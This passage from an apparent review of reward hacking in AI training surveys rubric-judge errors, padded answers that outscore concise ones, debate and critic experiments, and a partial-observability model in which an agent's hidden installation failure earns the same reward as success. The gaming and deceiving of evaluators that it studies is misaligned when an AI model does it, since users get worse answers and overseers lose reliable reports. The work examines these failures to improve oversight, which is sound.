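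Haste is a plausible reason. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers, check each for seven kinds of error and look up the facts. However, Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the time available, and the researchers who found more errors may also have been more knowledgeable or patient. Varying the time and the instructions separately, on the same answers, would show how much each contributes to the preference for length. ODIN doesn't provide this comparison, because its student raters all had the same guidelines and compared chatbots whose answers were similar in average length.

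The "Okay" habit doesn't fit any of the three explanations neatly. The counselling reward model learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, who know what a good reply looks like. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark one down for opening with "Okay", but would object after seeing that most replies start that way. Similarly, a reader comparing two stories can't tell that the chatbot uses "galactic" in nearly all its stories. Comparing two answers can't measure variety across conversations, however clear the instructions are and however much time the evaluator has.

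## Written rubrics in medicine and science: whether explicit criteria are enough

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave scores that tracked errors more closely after they had worked through a list of errors. Rubric-based training goes further and turns the list itself into the reward. Each question has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, which a physician or a language model has written in advance. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met:

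$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Evaluators don't compare pairs of answers, and developers don't fit a reward model to preferences. If vague criteria cause reward hacking, rubrics should reduce it, because the judge no longer has to guess what "better" means.

Suppose a rubric for the question about leftover rice has ten criteria of the form "mentions X", worth 0.9 each, and an eleventh, "contains no error", worth 1. A padded answer that mentions all ten points but makes a false claim scores 9 out of 10. A concise, correct answer that covers seven of the points scores 7.3. The worse answer scores higher even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly. The concise answer would score higher only if "contains no error" were worth more than 2.7, the combined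 value of the three points that the concise answer leaves out. Even then, only the first false claim in an answer would lower its score.

The judge can also misapply the rubric. If it overlooks the false claim, the padded answer gets a perfect 1.

Small differences in score are enough to influence training. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only these two answers, the padded one gets +1 and the concise one gets −1. They would still get these values if their scores were 0.90 and 0.89.

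### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's failures separately from the rubric's in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. In each subject, they trained one version with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that is more accurate but costs more to run.

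A panel of three stronger models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the chatbots' answers by the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical chatbots on HealthBench, a 2025 set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

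| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score: start, peak, end | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

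The rise in rejected credits is better evidence of hacking than their level. A judge that errs at random will newly credit some unmet criteria even if the chatbot never changes, so the steady 15–28% under GPT-OSS-120B may be ordinary error. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. If the share of rejected credits had risen because real improvements ran out while random errors continued, that score would have leveled off, since random errors go in both directions. Larger chatbots of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in rejected credits in medicine.

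The medical chatbot trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain after its score peaked, but it still finished well above its starting score.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe the training judge's error in each of 53,447 cases, and the errors fell into three groups of similar size. For the criterion "advises throwing the rice away and explains that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin", a judge might credit an answer that gives only the advice (this kind of error made up 36% of cases). It might also infer the explanation from a general warning about bacteria (35%), or accept a related claim, such as that reheating doesn't kill every bacterium (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

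A better judge makes fewer mistakes with the same rubric, so judge failure is mainly a problem of evaluator qualification. The rubric can contribute too. The criterion about the rice combines two requirements, so a judge can give full credit to a response that meets only one. Splitting the criterion would prevent this.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for studying these failures under more controlled conditions. Researchers plant known biases in an AI judge and observe how they trigger hacking.

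Another limitation is that only the judge is given the rubric during training. The chatbot is given the question and has to infer the criteria from its scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues added the rubric to the original medical chatbot's instructions, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric and at most 0.38 after training with GPT-4o-mini. The original chatbot could already satisfy most of the criteria but couldn't predict which ones a given rubric would contain.

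This led the researchers to a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They sampled answers from the chatbot with the rubric in its instructions and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the chatbot learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

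### Better rubric scores for worse answers

A rubric can reward worse answers even when the judge applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical chatbot that had trained with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with the original chatbot on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained chatbot's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

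| Rating without the rubric | Original chatbot | Trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward an answer for what it includes. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The rice example has almost the same balance. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

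However, more than half of the weight in the presence category belongs to criteria that require a specific fact, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer earns the credit only if it gets that fact right, so these criteria reward accuracy on the facts they list, but they don't penalize false claims about anything else.

The chatbot's behaviour fits the explanation. During training, its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. They didn't train a chatbot on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

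The judgment that the answers got worse also depends on criteria. The judges without rubrics were still given the five qualities in the table and told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. This may explain much of the drop, because the number of incorrect claims tended to rise as the chatbot met more criteria on a question, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect did not. Some readers would accept one more error in return for several more correct facts, though many would not on a medical question. The researchers didn't ask patients or physicians which answers they preferred.

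A better judge reduced the harm by more than half but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Rubric design probably caused at least part of the remaining decline.

The loss also varied with the questions, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on those from HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues call the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the rubrics' balance can't explain these ratings, because the judges didn't see those rubrics and the chatbot hadn't trained on them.

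### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. For example, a chatbot that opens every answer with a bulleted summary gets credit for organization only at steps that keep that criterion.

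GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions outside the training data. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter medical chatbot peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600.

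| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: gap between judges | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 points | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but left most of the gap in place. It hardly changed the best score a medical chatbot reached (31.5% with half the criteria dropped), so stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout. Developers would need a stronger judge, or a warning sign like the one from Mahmoud and colleagues, to know when to stop.

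The researchers also ran most settings only once. They ran the 50% setting twice for a four-billion-parameter medical chatbot, and the stronger judge's average scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Chance could therefore explain the gains in medicine, which were three points at most, but it is a less likely explanation for the seven-point gain in science.

Randomly dropping criteria can't make up for a missing penalty, because each criterion keeps its share of the weight over many steps. If training drops five of the eleven criteria in the rice example at random, the padded answer still scores higher than the concise one about 71% of the time and lower about 27% of the time.

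It also cannot fix badly chosen criteria. One training question asked for the typical age of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of the 16 criteria in its rubric required a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, while two others rewarded brevity. A single sentence giving the age as 1 to 4 years, with a peak between 2 and 3, would answer the question but meet only four of the criteria.

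The same rubric has three separate criteria for the upper age limit. If dropout removes one, the other two still reward the same content. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. This raised the stronger judge's score by another one or two points in most comparisons. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods like these do not repair the rubric's defects, and proposes fixing them before training starts.

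### Physicians applying the same criteria

Qualified people can disagree when they apply the same explicit criteria to the same answer, which suggests that such criteria don't fully remove subjectivity. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians had marked HealthBench criteria as met or unmet. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

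Chance could account for much of the agreement on the other 77.5%. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's κ, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. On these figures, κ is roughly 0.36.

Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases without these problems. Where the medicine was uncertain but no information was missing, they disagreed on 13.4%, barely more than in cases without these problems.

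This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from incomplete questions. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, for example, physicians may assume different weights. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. And because no physician judged the same case twice, the data can't be used to separate differences in standards from lapses of attention. Some subjectivity may remain even with explicit criteria, but the split verdicts don't show how much.

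Newer studies found higher agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts about chatbot answers, with a κ of 0.51. The study also shows that a clear criterion can be wrong for the reader, for instance if it requires another country's emergency number. Adapting criteria to Japan changed 17.7% of an AI judge's verdicts on them, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded again with the same criteria.

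In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians split each requirement into criteria that a judge could check separately and linked the medical claims to passages in the evidence. The researchers compared each physician with a verdict based on two colleagues, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. The average κ was 0.81, which isn't directly comparable with the other figures because of this method. Narrower criteria probably help, but they didn't remove the need for judgement. κ for individual physicians was between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

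Experts also differ over what belongs in a rubric. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how rubrics by different clinicians ranked the same AI-written clinical notes. The median rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means two rubrics put three quarters of the pairs of notes in the same order. A chatbot's training reward can therefore depend on which clinician wrote the rubric, even if the judge applies each rubric correctly.

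### Checking the stronger judge

Both training experiments measure hacking using the verdicts of stronger AI judges, which can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, where 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. That is about three to seven points below the panel members, yet training with it led to far more hacking. The test used ordinary answers from older models, and a judge may do much worse on answers from a chatbot trained to score well with it.

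The panel members agreed with one another far more than with the experts. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. AI judges can agree because they are right or because they rely on the same cues. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* reports an experiment in which two advanced models agreed 89% of the time on whether an article supported a summary, compared with 73% for human raters. Both models still did worse than a model trained for that task. If the panel and the training judge share a blind spot, a chatbot can exploit it without the panel rejecting anything.

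Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge can't make its score fall while the training judge's score rises. They concede that a bias could do this if it changed with the chatbot's writing, for instance if the stronger judge marked down headings and templates regardless of their content.

Neither study trained a chatbot on overall preferences for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether written criteria lead to less hacking than vague ones. Rubrics do make the faults easier to find. When an evaluator only records a preference for a padded answer about rice, developers can't see the reason for it. With a rubric, they can see which criteria earned the points, then split a compound criterion or increase the penalty for errors. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark gives no points to an answer that contains a listed safety-critical error, so the padded answer would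 come last if its false claim were on the list.

A rubric can still leave some faults unlisted, and the theorem about the cleaning robot implies that even a complete list needs the right weights. Adding a penalty can also shift the problem elsewhere, and Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of such shifts includes rubric rewards. The criterion "Contains no error" covers every false claim without listing any, but whatever its weight, only a judge who can recognize a false claim can apply it.

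## Ninety seconds with a long story: judges who cannot check the answer

Evaluators can miss a false claim because they lack knowledge, time or access to the evidence. In the leftover rice example, someone who has never heard of the toxin lacks knowledge, a food scientist with a few seconds to judge the answer lacks time, and a careful layman who isn't allowed to look anything up lacks access. Each shortage needs its own remedy, so developers can hire specialists, pay for longer work or supply documents. Specialists may do no better than laymen if they have to rush.

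Two experiments from 2022 tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI system by reading arguments for two competing answers, an approach called debate. They also measured how well people choose between two answers without the time or access to check either properly, as many evaluators do when they produce preference data.

### Excerpts helped and arguments didn't

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer that had tempted earlier readers. Fourteen hired writers read the texts and wrote arguments for assigned answers, each at most 500 characters long, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. They produced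 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, half of them for wrong answers. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

One question was about what showed a retired space pilot's humility. The correct answer was that he didn't expect people in an upscale bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending this wrong answer quoted real passages about the pilot's indifference to luxury and prestige.

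The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the full text. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through less than a tenth of a story in that time, so the judges had to skim or search. Some judges saw only the text, some also saw the writers' excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice. The table shows their accuracy for each method the researchers used to pick the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

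| What the judges saw | Wrong answer tempted hurried readers | Wrong answer tempting to readers of the full text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Text and excerpts | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Text, excerpts and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. In a follow-up survey, judges who said they read the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. About a quarter of the 91 respondents said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

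The experiment shows unreliable judgement, not reward hacking, because nobody trained a reward model or a policy on the choices. The error rate is higher than it would be for ordinary answers, since the researchers picked wrong answers known to tempt people. If the mistakes were all guesses, they would mostly average out over many records.

Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. Judges chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in the argument for it, although arguments for correct and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length. The effect is small, but a reward model can learn this kind of error. An extra excerpt for an answer had a larger effect. Judges chose that answer 4.2 points more often when they also saw arguments and 2.8 points more often when they didn't.

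### More time, and permission to abstain

In pilot rounds with a smaller group of judges, changing the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because judges could read only about a tenth of a story even in two minutes, and the researchers raised the limit between rounds, so judges with more time also had more practice. In the main experiment, most judges didn't use all their time. The median judge answered after 69 seconds with the text alone and in less than a minute with excerpts. Judges earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for each correct answer, which discouraged guessing but also rewarded completing more tasks.

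Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, allowed five minutes for each judgement and hired more carefully, keeping the better half of 32 judges from a pilot. They also had writers add a counter-argument to each argument, in case debate only works when each side answers the other. Judges could abstain. Under a mild incentive, abstaining paid unless a judge was at least 60% sure, and under a strong one, unless the judge was at least 75% sure. These are the results after the judges had seen the second round of material:

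| Incentive to abstain | What the judges saw besides the text | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Mild | Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When judges didn't abstain, they were right 78% to 83% of the time, and neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments changed their accuracy significantly. Bad writing is unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, the average was above seven. Arguments for correct answers also scored higher than those for wrong ones.

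The judges did better than the crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds, but the extra time may not be the reason. The judges had also passed a stricter selection and could skip the questions they found hardest.

Letting evaluators abstain is useful in preference data because a skipped comparison adds no wrong label. Among judges who saw arguments, the stronger incentive cut wrong answers from 20.7% to 13.3% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers by 7.5 percentage points. The remaining answers were still unreliable, since judges who were supposed to be at least 75% sure were wrong about one time in six.

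The two experiments deliberately varied judges' access to the text, but varied their time only loosely. Access and time are hard to separate because every judge could open the full text, and the excerpts mainly saved them from searching it. Knowledge didn't vary, since anyone who had read the story could answer the questions.

### Flaws that people missed without a time limit

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment on missed errors that Casper and colleagues cite. The clearest result comes from summaries written by people. The researchers, at OpenAI, asked writers to summarise some aspect of a text and deliberately include a flaw that was hard to detect. Other people, who had the source text and no time limit, then listed everything wrong with each summary. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time.

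These evaluators had time and access to the texts, which were stories, news and encyclopaedia articles that needed little specialist knowledge, but they may have lacked care. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists a lack of "expertise, care, or time" as reasons why evaluators miss subtle flaws. The instructions in the summary experiment may not have encouraged care. They told people to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time, but also to read only as much of the text as they needed. Evaluators who stop reading once they have something to write down can miss most of the flaws, even when they have plenty of time.

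Saunders and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a language model could help. Some evaluators also saw eight criticisms written by a model. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time and took about as long as the others. They did not seem to accept the model's criticisms regardless of whether they were true. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted evaluators to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones.

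Help also lowered the ratings. On summaries written by the model, unassisted evaluators found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found something 78% of the time and the average fell to 4.9. A reward model trained on the unassisted ratings would have learned from more generous scores. This would matter most if people missed subtle falsehoods but caught clumsy sentences, because the reward model would then learn to score fluent falsehoods highly.

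The models in this experiment are far behind current ones, so the gain from their criticism is weak evidence of what a critic can do now. The 27% measures what people found on their own, so it doesn't depend on the models.

### Specialists and non-specialists

To measure the effect of knowledge alone, researchers would have to give specialists and non-specialists the same answers, documents and amount of time. Comparisons between people often change several of these at once. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found many more factual errors than their crowdworkers did, but they may also have spent longer looking. The word "expert" can mislead too. In much of the research on debate, an expert is someone who has read the text and a non-expert is someone who hasn't, so the comparison is about access to the text.

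Researchers can make cleaner comparisons with AI judges because they can replace the model and keep everything else fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical chatbots with two different judges that had the same rubrics, so differences in criteria or access can't explain why the weaker judge gave more undeserved credit. The gap could still come from differences in reasoning, attention or medical knowledge. Specialists wouldn't settle everything either, since HealthBench's physicians often disagreed about the same answer.

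### Debate when the judge can't see the text

Later experiments found that debate helps, sometimes a lot. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions from the same collection of stories, but its judges never saw the text. Two copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, each argued for a different answer over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge could question a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time.

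| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The 88% is close to the 89% that people with access to the text reached in earlier work. The baseline differs from the one Parrish and colleagues used, so the results conflict only at first sight. Here the baseline judges saw only the question and the answers and had no evidence, so the improvement over them includes the effect of the quotations. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone. When Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI judges, quotations alone led to higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, and arguments without the quotation system led to lower accuracy. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

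Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that people judge better when someone finds them the evidence, and that argument adds little more. The studies also differ in other ways. The 2024 judges spent over a thousand hours on about 6,500 judgements, more than nine minutes each, and the researchers had kept only 21 of the original 30 judges after a test phase. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had picked poor quotations, and in a quarter the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence.

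Ordinary preference-based training resembles the single adviser more than the debate, because a chatbot presents its answer and nobody argues against it. Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and having another model choose the most convincing. AI judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate as the advisers became more persuasive, because the arguments for wrong answers improved more than those for correct ones. In debates, greater persuasiveness made the same judges more accurate. If a human judge questions a single adviser and no contrary evidence appears, there may be none, or the adviser may be leaving it out.

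Arnesen and colleagues obtained a similar result by training the models. They rewarded an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for winning debates before an AI judge that couldn't see the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training the model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing a case for each answer rather than from rebuttal, because the judge was almost as accurate as in a debate when it read side-by-side arguments from two advisers that hadn't seen each other's case.

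### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Experiments that hide a text from the judge test only the effect of lacking access to information. Someone checking a proof or a program may see all of it and still be unable to tell whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, included tasks of this kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater or adviser on nine sets of questions, and weaker models were among the judges. In three sets, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same question as the debaters.

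When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving judges the article helped all of them more. Without hidden material, the benefit of debate was small or absent. On the text-only questions, debate made GPT-3.5 significantly more accurate than answering alone, but did not significantly improve Gemini 1.0 Pro. It reduced the accuracy of the weakest judge and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may have suited them better to answering questions than to weighing arguments.

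Debate did better than a single adviser on every type of task, but the comparison favoured debate because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half of the time. The researchers therefore also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 84% of the text-only questions. Judges usually accepted the adviser's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly less likely to accept right ones.

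### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this arrangement with newer models and answers that a program could check. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A critic, the same model in a separate role, wrote whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

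The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had done its own checking. The last two columns give these rates.

| Proposer and critic, with judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
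|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

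A critic helped in three of the five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for when a critic helps. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, because otherwise the critic adds nothing useful. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it classified solutions about as well as the judge did. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

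The other condition is that the judge must check what the critic claims. If a critic writes that a program fails when the input list is empty, the judge can work through the program with an empty list, or it can just note that the two sides disagree. The judges that gained from a critic nearly always did their own checking. The other two checked less when a critic was present. The smaller gpt-oss model checked in 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic and in 31% with one.

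The explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that gained also used the most capable models. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, since a simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing. All the judges were AI models, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the verdicts.

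Rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement. Likewise, counter-arguments didn't help human readers in 2022, and Kenton and colleagues found that one round of debate worked about as well as three. A single independent criticism may be enough for labelling answers.

### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable improvement for training, because accepting a bad answer reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

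To see why, suppose GRPO, the algorithm from the rubric experiments, samples four answers to a question, and the judge scores each answer 1 or 0.

| The four answers | The judge's mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Accepts one | The accepted answer gets +1.73 and the others −0.58, so a wrong answer becomes more likely |
| All correct | Rejects one | The rejected answer gets −1.73 and the others +0.58, so other correct answers become more likely |
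| One correct, three wrong | Rejects the correct one | All scores are equal, so nothing changes |

The mistakes in the first two rows are equally large, but only the wrongly accepted answer moves the policy towards something false. If a judge reliably accepts one kind of flawed answer, training can also spread that flaw to other questions, because answers with it keep earning rewards.

Wrongly rejecting an answer can do harm. If two of the four answers are correct and the judge rejects one of them, that answer gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones. A judge who regularly rejects correct answers because they sound hesitant will make hesitant answers rarer, even on subjects where hesitation is justified.

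## Training on the approval of hurried evaluators

If judges wrongly accept one answer in five, training on their verdicts can raise that share, because a policy rewarded for acceptance learns to produce more such answers. An early example is the simulated robot hand that moved between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the RLHF system behind it, developed with DeepMind, in which an evaluator compared pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each. The system collected more choices where it was least certain. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

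The grasping task went wrong because the evaluators saw only flat images. They knew what a grasp was and agreed that they wanted one, so neither subjectivity nor vague criteria can explain the mistake. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and changed only what the evaluators could see. It published no success rates from before and after the change, so this evidence is anecdotal.

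### Two outputs that look the same

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases, which they call partial observability. Their evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. She then compares two observations by the value she expects each to have:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(k\,[V(o)-V(o')]\big), \qquad V(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

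Here $s$ is a full course of events, $G(s)$ is its true value, and $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to $s$ after seeing $o$. The constant $k$ measures how consistently she follows her own estimates. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. If data is unlimited and the same events always produce the same observation, the reward model learns $V$ instead of $G$, and the policy it scores highest is the one whose behaviour looks best.

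For example, suppose an AI agent has to install a program, and the evaluator reads only the log. A working installation is worth 4. A failure that leaves an error in the log is worth 0. A failure with a clean log is worth −4, because the user goes on to rely on a program that doesn't work. The evaluator believes that 75% of clean logs come from working installations, so she values any clean log at $0.75\times4+0.25\times(-4)=2$. With $k=1$, her choices lead to these scores:

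| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Chance that she prefers it to a visible failure | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working installation | Nothing wrong | 4 | 88% | 2 |
| Hidden failure | Nothing wrong | −4 | 88% | 2 |
| Visible failure | An error | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The first two outcomes are equally likely to be approved but differ by 8 in true value. The reward model scores them equally, and it scores the hidden failure above the visible one, even though the visible failure has the higher true value.

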